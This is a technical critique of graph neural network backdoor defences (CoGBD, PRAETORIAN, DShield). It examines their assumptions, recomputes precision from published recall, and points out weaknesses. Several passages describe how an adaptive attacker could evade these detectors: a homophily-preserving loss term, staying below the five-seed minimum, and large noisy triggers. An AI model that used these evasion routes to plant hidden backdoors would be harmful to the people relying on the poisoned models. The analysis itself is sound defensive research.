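The clustering step also assumes that clean nodes are the majority in every class. Yu and colleagues tested up to 30 target nodes on Cora, where they list 541 labelled nodes, or about 77 per class. Other researchers commonly use 40 target nodes and label only a tenth of the graph. With those settings, an average class would have about 30 correctly labelled nodes, fewer than the 40 target nodes, so DShield could mistake the poisoned group for the clean one.

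## CoGBD: flagging a fixed share of nodes and reporting only recall

DShield finds feature triggers by training one model with labels and another without them. CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), which Pan and Chen published in May 2026, looks for poisoned nodes that no longer resemble their neighbours, a simpler sign that feature triggers and subgraph triggers may share. CoGBD reduced attack success to nearly zero in most tests, including those with SPEAR, which RIGBD cannot stop. However, it flags 3% of the nodes regardless of how many are poisoned, and the published tables give recall without precision. The recall figures are detailed enough to estimate precision, which seems very high on some graphs and low on others.

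### Feature-based homophily

Pan and Chen define the feature-based homophily of a node $v$ as

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v)=\text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u\in\mathcal N(v)\}\big)$$

where $x_v$ holds the node's features, $\mathcal N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, AGGR combines their features (by averaging, for example) and sim is a similarity measure such as cosine.

Suppose a node has features (1, 0) and its four neighbours average (0.8, 0.6), so its homophily is 0.80. If an attacker attaches a trigger node with features (0, 5), the neighbours' average becomes (0.64, 1.48) and homophily falls to 0.40. The attacker could instead change the node's own features to (1, −0.5), which lowers homophily to 0.45 without adding an edge.

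Chen, Yang and colleagues had already defined nearly the same measure, which they called "node-centric homophily", in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), although Pan and Chen call theirs novel. Node-centric homophily weights each neighbour by its number of links.

Poisoned nodes had lower average homophily than clean ones in all of Pan and Chen's measurements, but the gap varied a lot. Under SPEAR, target nodes on OGB-arxiv averaged 0.09 and clean nodes 0.81. On Flickr, the averages were 0.31 and 0.32.

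### What the theorem assumes

Pan and Chen present a theorem that any effective backdoor attack makes the average homophily of poisoned nodes lower than that of clean nodes. The proof uses a linear GNN, averages the neighbours' features and replaces cosine similarity with the inner product. The result depends mostly on the proof's other assumptions.

The first assumption is that the average homophily of clean nodes is at least the mean of the whole graph. If a share $p$ of the nodes is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned averages are $C$ and $B$, that mean is $(1-p)C+pB$. $C$ is at least this large only if $C\ge B$, so in a graph made up of just these two groups, the assumption is almost the same as the conclusion.

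The second assumption is that pushing a target node towards the target class moves it, on average, away from its neighbours' features. This is reasonable when the node comes from another class, but doubtful for clean-label attacks, whose target nodes already belong to the target class and probably have many neighbours in it. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) describes one such attack, CGBA, which plants feature triggers and is meant to keep neighbouring nodes similar. Pan and Chen did not test CoGBD on clean-label attacks.

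For feature triggers, the proof also splits the attacker's change into a part that pushes the node towards the target class and a remainder, and assumes that the remainder does not make the node more like its neighbours. Pan and Chen argue that a rational attacker has no incentive to use the remainder to increase this similarity, but an attacker who expects CoGBD does. For subgraph triggers, the proof assumes that the trigger lowers the target node's similarity to its neighbours by some minimum amount.

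Even then, the proof compares the target nodes' homophily before and after the attack, so it also depends on the targets starting out no more homophilous than clean nodes. If clean nodes have an average homophily of 0.83 and an attacker chooses targets at 0.95, a drop of 0.10 leaves the targets at 0.85, still above the clean average.

Chen and colleagues had already built attacks that protect homophily. They studied attackers who add nodes at test time, and found that optimising those nodes for damage made them so unlike their neighbours that a defender could easily prune them. They then rewarded the attack for keeping the added nodes' homophily high:

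$$\min\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_u$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ is the original attack loss, $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of added nodes and $h_u$ is the homophily of node $u$. In tests on six benchmarks, the altered attacks broke defences that rely on homophily. A backdoor attacker could add a similar term when training a trigger generator, but Pan and Chen did not test any attack designed to evade CoGBD.

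### Ranking nodes by reconstruction error

CoGBD does not rank nodes by homophily directly. It trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph, with a two-layer GCN as the encoder and two small decoders. One decoder rebuilds each node's features and the other rebuilds the combined features of its neighbours. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\lVert X-\hat X\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert M-\hat M\rVert_F^2+\beta\lVert X-\hat M\rVert_F^2$$

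where $X$ holds the node features, $M$ holds the combined neighbour features and the hats mark the rebuilt versions. The third term compares a node's own features with its rebuilt neighbourhood, so it corresponds to homophily. Because most nodes are clean, the network mainly learns how clean nodes relate to their neighbours.

The suspicion score $e_i$ is the same sum for a single node. Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=4$. A clean node with errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on the three terms scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.5. An in-distribution trigger node might have a similar first error, 0.3, but fit its surroundings badly, with errors of 0.4 and 1.1 on the other two terms, so it would score 0.3 + 0.4 + 4.4 = 5.1.

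CoGBD then flags the top 3% of nodes by score. It treats flagged nodes without labels as suspected trigger nodes and deletes all their edges. It treats flagged nodes with labels as suspected target nodes and keeps them in the graph for the next stage.

Homophily alone does not explain which nodes CoGBD catches. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger nodes had average homophily of 0.80, close to the clean average of 0.83, and CoGBD found all of them. DPGBA's trigger nodes averaged only 0.09, yet CoGBD missed almost a third of them. This is probably because the score also depends on how ordinary a node's own features are. Zhang and Dai found that triggers from earlier generator-based attacks, a group that includes UGBA, typically have feature vectors that are easy to tell from those of clean nodes. An ablation also fits this explanation, since removing the first term of the loss raised UGBA's success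 rate on OGB-arxiv from 2.9% to 55.7%, while the rates for the other three attacks stayed below 0.1%.

### Training with softened penalties

In the second stage, CoGBD trains a new classifier to predict the labels of ordinary nodes and to avoid the labels of suspected target nodes. Clean nodes in the flagged group would then teach the model to reject correct labels. To limit the damage, CoGBD gives each node a suspicion value and two weights:

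$$s_i=\sigma\left(-\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right),\qquad w_i^L=(1-s_i)^a,\qquad w_i^S=s_i^b$$

$\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid function, and $\tau$, $a$ and $b$ control how sharply the weights change. The training loss is

$$\sum_{v_i\in V_L}w_i^L\,\ell(f(v_i),y_i)-\lambda\sum_{v_i\in V_S}w_i^S\,\ell(f(v_i),y_i)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled training nodes, $V_S$ is the set of suspected target nodes, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of suppression.

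The minus sign inside the sigmoid is probably a misprint. Pan and Chen explain that a larger $s_i$ means a more suspicious node, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. With $\tau=0.5$, a node whose error is three standard deviations above the mean gets 0.002, when the explanation calls for 0.998. (Their introduction does describe the weights as inversely related to the errors, which matches the printed sign.)

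Even without the minus sign, the weights might do little to soften the penalty on clean nodes flagged by mistake. If the errors followed a bell curve, the top 3% would start 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, where $s_i$ is already 0.98. A clean node just above that threshold would get almost the full penalty unless $b$ were large. The weights would help more with target nodes that CoGBD failed to flag, since $w_i^L$ reduces the influence of labelled nodes with above-average errors.

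### Results on OGB-arxiv and other graphs

The table shows results on OGB-arxiv with 565 target nodes, in percent. A GCN trained on the clean graph was 65.17% accurate.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, CoGBD | Clean accuracy, CoGBD | Target-node recall | Trigger-node recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 92.72 | 0.00 | 65.08 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| UGBA | 99.14 | 2.88 | 65.42 | 91.27 | 100.00 |
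| DPGBA | 96.75 | 0.06 | 65.98 | 85.92 | 69.27 |
| SPEAR | 96.56 | 0.00 | 67.23 | 100.00 | No trigger nodes |

On the other three graphs, attack success was at most 1.2%, apart from 7.3% for SPEAR on PubMed. The defence also worked with two other types of GNN, GAT and GraphSAGE, where no attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time. The GAT results on Flickr are somewhat suspect, though, because clean accuracy was exactly 40.35% under all four attacks and attack success was exactly zero. A model would get the same results if it put every node in a single class other than the attacker's target.

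SPEAR's triggers may have been unusually easy to detect. Ding and colleagues train SPEAR to keep a node's changed features similar to the original ones, but don't train it to keep them similar to the neighbours' features. On OGB-arxiv, the attack can change only five of a node's 128 features, yet average homophily fell by about nine tenths. A change at right angles to the neighbours' features would have to be about nine times as long as the original feature vector to cause that drop. A version of SPEAR that made smaller changes would be a harder test for CoGBD.

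Recall also varied between tests with the same stated settings. Pan and Chen report target-node recall of 91%, 90% and 66% for UGBA on OGB-arxiv, and between 77% and 86% for DPGBA.

The paper describes CoGBD as the first defence that works against both subgraph and feature triggers. That claim is hard to support, because Yu and colleagues had tested DShield on both kinds in 2025, and Du, Liu and colleagues had presented another such defence, A2GBD, in April 2026. A2GBD trains an agent to choose repairs for suspicious nodes, such as cutting edges or averaging a node's features with those of its neighbours. In the main tests of A2GBD, which included SPEAR, attack success was at most 0.7%.

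Du and colleagues also report recall of 85% to 91% and precision of 84% to 90% on OGB-arxiv. These figures are hard to reconcile with their settings, which list 565 triggers but only 125 candidate nodes. Even if all the candidates were target nodes, recall could not exceed 22%.

### Estimating precision from the published recall

Pan and Chen omit precision from their tables but plot it for SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, and they acknowledge that it can be relatively low because so few nodes are poisoned. With 565 target nodes and a detector that always flags 3% of nodes, precision there could not exceed about 11%.

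For the other attacks, we can estimate precision by multiplying each recall by the number of poisoned nodes of that kind, adding the results and dividing by the number of flagged nodes. Under GTA on OGB-arxiv, the calculation is:

1. CoGBD found 100% of 565 target nodes, which is 565.
2. Each target node has a three-node trigger, so there are 1,695 trigger nodes. CoGBD found all of them.
3. That makes 2,260 poisoned nodes among those flagged.
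4. The full graph has 169,343 nodes, or 171,038 with the triggers, and 3% of that is 5,131.
5. Precision is 2,260 / 5,131, or 44%.

The same steps give these estimates for GTA on all four graphs:

| Graph | Target nodes found | Trigger nodes found | Nodes flagged | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 | 85 | 94% |
| PubMed | 122 of 160 | 480 of 480 | 606 | 99% |
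| Flickr | 155 of 160 | 160 of 480 | 2,692 | 12% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 of 565 | 1,695 of 1,695 | 5,131 | 44% |

Precision is high on the two small graphs because poisoned nodes, once the triggers are in place, make up a larger share of the graph (5.7% of Cora and 3.2% of PubMed) than the share CoGBD flags. On Flickr, they make up only 0.7%, and about 2,380 of the 2,692 flagged nodes would be clean, even though target-node recall was 97%.

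These figures are inferences, and they depend on which graph the 3% refers to. If it refers to the usual training graph (80% of the nodes) plus the triggers, CoGBD would flag 4,115 nodes on OGB-arxiv and 2,156 on Flickr, with precision of 55% and 15%. But it would flag only 69 nodes on Cora and 488 on PubMed, fewer than the 80 and 602 poisoned nodes that the recall figures imply, so this smaller base cannot be right for those two graphs.

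Another test points to the full graph. When Pan and Chen flagged 1% of OGB-arxiv under GTA, recall was 100% for trigger nodes and 2.85% for target nodes, which means about 1,711 poisoned nodes were flagged. One percent of the full graph plus triggers is 1,710 nodes, while 1% of the smaller graph is only 1,372, so the code may have calculated the cutoff from the size of the whole dataset.

Some results don't fit either base for the 3%. On Cora, the recall figures imply that CoGBD found 117 poisoned nodes under UGBA and 107 under DPGBA, but flagging 3% of the full graph plus triggers would cover only 85 nodes. Pan and Chen describe 3% as the default, so they may have used a larger share in those tests.

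The number of false alarms among labelled nodes matters most for the second stage. If one in ten of the 2,871 clean nodes flagged on OGB-arxiv had a label, CoGBD would train against about 287 correct labels as well as the 565 false ones, and precision for suspected target nodes would be 66%. Keeping only the suspected target nodes with the most common label, presumably the target class, could remove most of these false alarms in a graph with 40 classes, but CoGBD does not do this.

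### How the attack budget changes the estimates

Because CoGBD flags about the same number of nodes whatever the attacker does, its precision depends heavily on the attack budget. Pan and Chen varied the number of target nodes on OGB-arxiv. The precision columns below use the full graph as the base.

| Target nodes | Target-node recall, GTA | Estimated precision, GTA | Target-node recall, SPEAR | Estimated precision, SPEAR |
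|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 89% | 9% | 99% | 2% |
| 339 | 100% | 27% | 100% | 7% |
| 565 | 100% | 44% | 95% | 11% |
| 791 | 100% | 61% | 85% | 13% |
| 1,017 | 98% | 78% | 77% | 15% |

From the smallest to the largest budget, recall under SPEAR fell by 22 percentage points while estimated precision rose about sevenfold. Recall alone therefore makes the detector look best against the smallest attack, where about 98% of its flags were wrong. The attack success rate was at most 6.1% for all four attacks at all five budgets.

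Trigger size had a less consistent effect. With one-node triggers, CoGBD found all of the trigger nodes but only 36% of GTA's target nodes, 52% of UGBA's and 62% of DPGBA's. With five-node triggers, target-node recall was at least 90% for all three attacks. However, recall for DPGBA's trigger nodes fell from 100% to 18%, although Pan and Chen write that larger triggers make both kinds of node easier to detect. One possible reason for the drop is that most of a trigger node's neighbours in a larger trigger are other trigger nodes, which may resemble it. Attack success was still no higher than 5.2%.

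### What false alarms cost

Pan and Chen also varied the share of nodes that CoGBD flags. The table shows their results for GTA on OGB-arxiv, with precision estimated as before.

| Share flagged | Target-node recall | Estimated precision | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.85% | about 100% | 0.00% | 65.08% |
| 3% | 100% | 44% | 0.00% | 65.11% |
| 5% | 100% | 26% | 0.00% | 65.18% |
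| 8% | 100% | 17% | 0.00% | 64.26% |
| 10% | 100% | 13% | 24.37% | 63.55% |

Flagging 1% of nodes stopped GTA even though CoGBD missed nearly all the target nodes, presumably because it had disconnected every trigger. UGBA's success rate was also zero at 1%, although CoGBD found none of its target nodes. Flagging 10% made the defence against GTA worse despite perfect recall. Pan and Chen attribute this to the noise that false positives add to training.

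Removing the softening weights, so that every suspected target node gets the same penalty, gives the clearest sign that false alarms lower accuracy. Under GTA on OGB-arxiv, accuracy fell from 65.08% to 60.51%, and it fell by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points under the other three attacks. The weights also affect nodes that CoGBD did not flag, so false alarms may not account for the whole drop.

A few hundred wrongly flagged nodes could do this much harm because the penalty, like RIGBD's, has no natural limit.

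With the weights in place, CoGBD lost little or no accuracy on unattacked graphs, where every flag is a false positive. Its accuracy there was between 0.8 points lower and 0.3 points higher than an ordinary GCN's.

The suppression strength $\lambda$ involves the same trade-off. As Pan and Chen raised it from 0 to 1 on OGB-arxiv, attack success fell and clean accuracy gradually declined. They found that 0.1 usually balanced the two well. At that setting, a suspected target node counts for at most a tenth as much as an ordinary node with full weight. The sharpness setting $\tau$ worked best between 0.4 and 0.6, and UGBA's success rate rose to about 6% at either end of the range they tried. As with MAD's cutoffs, a defender could not use attack success to tune either value.

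## PRAETORIAN: scoring both trigger nodes and target nodes

CoGBD flags the same share of nodes in every graph, so its precision depends on how many nodes the attacker poisoned. PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues also published in May 2026, uses nodes' scores and labels to decide how many to flag, and can flag none. It gives every node two scores, uses them to find target nodes, and then searches near those for trigger nodes. Yang and colleagues report average recall and precision above 90% for both target and trigger nodes.

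### Two ways to influence a target node

A backdoor works only if the trigger changes the target node's prediction. An attacker can do this with a few trigger nodes that each have a large effect, or with several that have a large effect together. Suppose either node in a two-node trigger raises the probability of the target class from 5% to 15% on its own, but both together raise it to 95%. The individual effects, which Yang and colleagues call external influence, add up to 20 percentage points. The other 70 points come from the nodes' combined effect, which they call internal correlation.

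They prove that at least one of these two parts must be at least half as large as the trigger's total effect. This follows from the triangle inequality, since two parts both smaller than half could not add up to the whole. But a defender who does not know the trigger nodes cannot calculate either part, so PRAETORIAN uses two substitute scores. In 40 runs on Cora and PubMed, the substitutes had rank correlations of 0.66 (external) and 0.61 (internal) with the exact quantities. The theorem does not limit how high clean nodes can score, so it does not guarantee precision.

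### The internal score

The internal score measures how easily a network can guess a node's features when it sees only the surrounding graph. It comes from a masked graph autoencoder, a design that Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *GraphMAE*, introduced for learning from graphs without labels. During training, PRAETORIAN hides the features of 10% of the nodes at a time and trains the network to reconstruct them. It then hides one node at a time and computes

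$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}}(i)=\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^{\gamma},\qquad S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\mathcal L_{\text{int}}(i)}$$

where $x_i$ holds the node's real features, $x_i'$ holds the reconstruction and $\gamma$ is 3. If the cosine similarity between them is 0.9, the score is 1,000. If it is 0.5, the score is only 8. With $\gamma=1$ the two scores would be 10 and 2, which is a much smaller contrast. In a test on Cora, values of $\gamma$ from 3 to 9 all gave the same results, but $\gamma=1$ reduced recall for trigger nodes from 92% to 35%.

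OD treats a high reconstruction error as suspicious, whereas PRAETORIAN treats a low one as suspicious. The difference is in what the network can see. OD's autoencoder receives the node's own features and compresses them, so a high error means that the node is unusual. (With too little compression, the network could simply copy its input, a risk that Hou and colleagues avoid by hiding features.)

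PRAETORIAN's autoencoder has to infer a node's features from its neighbours. This is hard for most clean nodes, because the papers that a paper cites give only a rough idea of its vocabulary. It is much easier for a node in a DPGBA trigger, whose three nodes all link to each other. Liu and colleagues found that DPGBA's triggers on Cora also have almost identical features, so the two visible nodes reveal the third. The same pattern recurs at other target nodes, where the network can learn it. OD can score a trigger node like this as normal even though its features are far more predictable than those of most clean nodes.

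Hou and colleagues usually hide a much larger share of nodes, such as 50%, which would probably work less well for this detector. For any node in a three-node trigger, the other two are both visible during training about 81% of the time if 10% of nodes are hidden, compared with 25% if half are hidden.

### The external score

For the external score, PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move:

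$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\operatorname*{mean}_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j)+\mathrm{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j)\big]$$

$\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, and $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are the class probabilities for neighbour $j$ before and after the change. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which RIGBD uses. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is a symmetric version that cannot exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69).

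Suppose there are two classes and a trigger node's only neighbour is its target. When PRAETORIAN hides the trigger node, the target's probability of being in the target class falls from 95% to 5%. KL is 2.65 and JS is 0.49, so the score is 3.14. If the trigger node also had two neighbours whose predictions did not change, the score, averaged over the three neighbours, would drop to 1.05. A dense trigger can lower the score further, since the remaining trigger nodes may keep the target's prediction unchanged.

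### Combining the scores

PRAETORIAN first runs its detection procedure with each score separately and counts the nodes flagged as targets ($N_v$) and as trigger nodes ($N_t$). It then adds the scores with weights based on those counts:

$$S=w_{\text{int}}\,S_{\text{int}}+w_{\text{ext}}\,S_{\text{ext}}$$

Each weight $w$ is the product $N_vN_t$ from the run with that score. If the run with the internal score flags 10 target nodes and 30 trigger nodes, that score's weight is 300. A score that produces no flags gets a weight of zero, which keeps an uninformative score from adding noise. However, the weight depends on the number of flags, correct or not, so a score that produced many false alarms would also gain weight.

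Equal weights worked less well on PubMed, where recall for DPGBA's target nodes fell from 100% to 51% and recall for SBA's fell from 92% to 31%, though recall for UGBA's rose from 95% to 98%. The two scores have very different scales and PRAETORIAN does not normalise them, so with equal weights one score may dominate the other.

### From scores to flagged nodes

1. Raise every score to at least the third power and pass it along the edges, once per GNN layer, so that a suspicious trigger node raises its target's score. Ignore edges between labelled training nodes.
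2. Test whether the labelled nodes' scores form two separate groups. If they do not, flag nothing.
3. Sort these scores, and find the largest gap between neighbouring scores within the top 10%. The nodes above the gap are the seeds.
4. Keep only labels that at least five seeds share. If there are none, flag nothing.
5. If one label remains, treat it as the target class. Go down the ranking until three nodes in a row have other labels, and flag every node above them that has the target label. If several labels remain, flag only the seeds that carry them.
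6. Search the neighbourhoods of the flagged target nodes, and flag as a trigger node any node that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring flagged target in the group.

With scores in decreasing order, $\tilde s_{(1)}\ge\tilde s_{(2)}\ge\dots$, the cutoff in step 3 comes after position

$$k^\star=\arg\max_{1\le k<K}\big(\tilde s_{(k)}-\tilde s_{(k+1)}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of nodes in the top 10%.

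Suppose a clean paper with label A has the highest score, five target nodes with label C come next, and the largest gap in scores comes after them. Label A has only one seed, so PRAETORIAN drops it and takes C as the target class. RIGBD would have taken A, flagged the clean paper and missed the attack. But if only four target nodes had scored above the gap, PRAETORIAN would have flagged nothing.

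Step 6 does not need labels or the trigger's size, but it depends on the earlier steps. If PRAETORIAN misses a target node, it will usually miss the trigger too.

Finally, PRAETORIAN deletes the flagged nodes and trains a new classifier $f$ on the remaining graph $\mathcal G_F$, while penalising it for predicting the target class on the flagged nodes in the original poisoned graph $\mathcal G_T$. For a single target class $y_t$, the loss is

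$$\sum_{v\in V_F}\ell\big(f(\mathcal G_F,v),y_v\big)-\sum_{v\in V_{\text{target}}\cup V_{\text{trigger}}}\ell\big(f(\mathcal G_T,v),y_t\big)$$

where $V_F$ holds the remaining labelled nodes. Yang and colleagues call the second part unlearning. RIGBD has a similar penalty, but applies it only to suspected target nodes.

### Recall and precision

Yang and colleagues tested four attacks on four graphs. Each trigger had three nodes, and there were 10 target nodes on Cora, 40 on PubMed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv. Each cell gives recall and then precision for target nodes, in percent.

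| Graph | SBA | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 / 100 | 86.0 / 98.0 | 100 / 98.2 | 100 / 91.2 |
| PubMed | 91.5 / 100 | 75.6 / 96.8 | 94.5 / 100 | 100 / 97.1 |
| Flickr | 100 / 97.0 | 100 / 99.4 | 99.4 / 100 | 100 / 98.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 99.9 / 100 | 88.9 / 100 | 91.0 / 100 | 86.6 / 100 |

PRAETORIAN's precision averaged 98.52% and its recall 94.58%. For trigger nodes, the averages were 98.64% and 91.20%. PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85% to 0.55%, compared with 35% to 62% for the four other defences rerun in the paper. Its highest attack success rate was 3.67%, for UGBA on PubMed. Clean accuracy was on average 0.62 percentage points lower than for a GCN trained on a clean graph.

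The OGB-arxiv results are the most impressive because such a large graph has many clean nodes that could trigger a false alarm. PRAETORIAN's precision there was 100.00% for all four attacks, so it flagged no clean nodes as targets in 20 runs. The lowest precision in the table, 91.2% for DPGBA on Cora, corresponds to about one false alarm per run.

Recall was lowest on PubMed, at 75.55% for GTA's target nodes and 70.33% for SBA's trigger nodes. Yang and colleagues say these attacks tend to produce disconnected triggers there, with only one trigger node affecting the target, which weakens the internal score. They add that some target nodes already belong to the target class, so hiding the trigger hardly changes their predictions, which weakens the external score. This overlap should be more common on PubMed than on the other graphs because PubMed has only three classes. Despite the missed nodes,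 GTA's success rate was only 0.27%.

These results come from a detector that uses a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Detectors using other GNN types were less reliable on Cora. With a GCN, recall for SBA's target nodes fell from 100% to 52%, and precision fell to 61%. With a GIN, precision for DPGBA's target nodes fell to 69%. No attack succeeded more than 9.4% of the time in these tests.

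### Each score alone

The two scores fail on different attacks. The table shows the percentage recall for target nodes and the attack success rate (ASR) when each score is used alone, for some of the cases where the results differ most.

| Attack and graph | Recall, internal only | ASR, internal only | Recall, external only | ASR, external only | Recall, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.0 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 0.0 | 88.9 |
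| UGBA, PubMed | 19.0 | 54.4 | 92.0 | 4.1 | 94.5 |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 91.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 91.0 |
| DPGBA, PubMed | 100 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 88.1 | 100 |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 86.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.7 | 86.6 |

In all 16 combinations of attack and graph, PRAETORIAN found at least as many target nodes with both scores as with the better one alone. This is good evidence for using both scores, and for weights that can effectively switch one off.

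Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the trigger's shape. DPGBA's dense triggers still work when one node is hidden, so the external score is low. GTA and UGBA often use a single trigger node, so there are no other trigger nodes to reveal its features. This explanation fits four of the five rows. The exception is UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where the internal score worked and the external score detected nothing, even though each target has only one trigger node. UGBA trains its triggers to resemble their targets, so the target node may reveal the trigger node's hidden features.

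Some of the averages appear to combine runs that succeeded completely with runs that failed completely. For SBA on PubMed, the internal score alone had exactly 80% recall and 80% precision for target nodes. Four perfect runs and one that flagged nothing would give those figures.

### Why removing the flagged nodes is not enough

Yang and colleagues also tested a variant that deletes the flagged nodes and retrains normally, without unlearning. The attacks still succeeded on 66.07% of triggered nodes on average. Separate runs compared three repairs, each starting from the same flagged nodes. The figures are average attack success rates, in percent.

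| Graph | Removal only | Removal, with unlearning on target nodes | Removal, with unlearning on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62.4 | 4.7 | 0.8 |
| PubMed | 70.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| OGB-arxiv | 65.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

They attribute the poor result of removal to backdoor effects that remain in the training graph. This explanation is plausible on OGB-arxiv, where an average recall of about 92% means that roughly 48 of the 565 target nodes remain. It is harder to believe on Cora. If detection there was as good as in the main experiment, an average of only 0.35 of the ten target nodes remained, which is very few to produce an attack success rate of 62%.

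The triggers may instead be partly effective even on models that never learned the backdoor, as DPGBA's are. But to explain a rate of 62%, they would have to be considerably stronger than those Zhang and colleagues tested. Testing the triggers behind the 62% rate on a model trained on the clean graph would show how much of that rate comes from missed nodes.

### False alarms without an attack

A sorted list always has a largest gap, so steps 2 and 4 have to stop PRAETORIAN from flagging nodes in a clean graph. Yang and colleagues ran it five times on a clean version of each graph. It flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, but averaged 2.2 per run on PubMed and 3.2 on OGB-arxiv.

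The median number of false alarms was zero on both graphs, so at least three of the five runs on each graph had none. The 11 flagged nodes on PubMed must therefore have come from one or two runs, and so must the 16 on OGB-arxiv. A defender with a clean graph like these would usually see no flags, but would sometimes see a group of at least five that looked like an attack. With only five runs per graph, the rate of such false alarms is very uncertain.

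Accuracy fell slightly, by an average of 0.04 percentage points on PubMed and 0.22 on OGB-arxiv. PRAETORIAN returns the normally trained model when it flags nothing, so the whole loss on OGB-arxiv presumably came from the runs with false alarms. If so, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points in each of those runs.

### What the five-node rule gains and gives up

The rule in step 4 raises precision because unrelated clean outliers seldom share a label. If five of them scored above the gap and their labels were random, the chance that all five matched would be 1 in 81 with PubMed's three classes and about 1 in 2.6 million with OGB-arxiv's 40. But the false alarms on OGB-arxiv show that real outliers are not independent, since a group of similar papers from one field can have high scores and the same correct label.

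Yang and colleagues varied the minimum on Cora with ten target nodes and averaged the results over four attacks. All figures except the minimum are percentages.

| Minimum seeds per label | ASR | Precision, trigger nodes | Recall, trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.4 | 97.0 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| 11 | 46.2 | 49.3 | 50.0 |

Raising the minimum from one to three improved recall as well as precision. With a minimum of one, a single clean node can make its own label count as a second target class. PRAETORIAN then skips the search down the ranking in step 5, so it misses target nodes below the gap.

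The last two rows show that once the minimum is close to the number of target nodes, the rule starts to reject real attacks, and the defender then does no unlearning. With the default minimum of five, an attacker who used four target nodes would normally escape detection, however suspicious those nodes were. Yang and colleagues did not test fewer than ten target nodes, so it is unclear how well such an attack would work. It might be feasible on Cora, where ten are enough for a success rate above 94% with UGBA or DPGBA. It would probably fail on OGB-arxiv, since attacks there need far more target nodes. The rule could also be much stricter on that graph, where PRAETORIAN still detected the attacks with a minimum of 100.

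The rule also affects larger attacks if their nodes are hard to detect. Suppose each target node has a 30% chance of scoring above the gap. With 40 target nodes, at least five will do so 99.7% of the time, but with ten the chance is only 15%.

### One-node clean-label attacks

Yang and colleagues designed their hardest small attack to weaken both scores. It uses a single trigger node, so there are no other trigger nodes to make it predictable. Its target nodes already belong to the target class, so their predictions change little without the trigger. The table shows results for the DPGBA version on Cora, in percent.

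| Target nodes | ASR, no defence | ASR, PRAETORIAN | Target-node recall | Target-node precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7 | 18.1 | 28.0 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 70.9 | 15.8 | 33.0 | 84.1 |
| 40 | 67.0 | 0.4 | 60.5 | 95.6 |
| 80 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 98.1 |
| 160 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 99.4 |

With ten target nodes, PRAETORIAN found fewer than three per run on average, and about half of its flags were wrong. Adding target nodes made the attack easier to detect without making it much more successful. The UGBA version had a higher success rate without a defence, at 92.2%, but PRAETORIAN found 84% of its target nodes and reduced that rate to 6.8%.

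These tests may not represent the best clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues adapted UGBA and DPGBA because they found no public code for attacks designed for this setting. BA-Logic, the attack in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, trains triggers that the model treats as important to its prediction. This could make the attack more successful but might also raise the external score. CGBA, from *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, plants its triggers in node features, so step 6 would have no trigger nodes to find.

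### Attackers who know the defence

In a stricter test, the attacker had a full copy of PRAETORIAN and used it to train DPGBA's triggers. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped initial detection, but the third still scored highly, and the other two were detected when the scores spread along the edges. Recall for trigger nodes was 86%, and attack success fell from 98.1% to zero. The attack had also already reduced clean accuracy to 71.6%, which made it conspicuous.

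Another attack made its triggers weaker in training than at test time by randomly removing trigger nodes and shrinking their features. PRAETORIAN reduced this attack's success rate to zero in all five configurations, although recall for target nodes dropped to 65% when the attacker removed 90% of the trigger nodes. PRAETORIAN also worked against attacks with several target classes, with recall and precision of at least 92% for both trigger and target nodes.

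Large, noisy triggers were more successful. Yang and colleagues took SBA's random triggers and added noise with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features, which makes hidden trigger nodes hard to reconstruct. They also linked each target to all of its trigger nodes, so that no single trigger node had much effect. With up to 100 trigger nodes per target and up to 160 targets on Cora, some versions of the attack kept high success rates after the defence.

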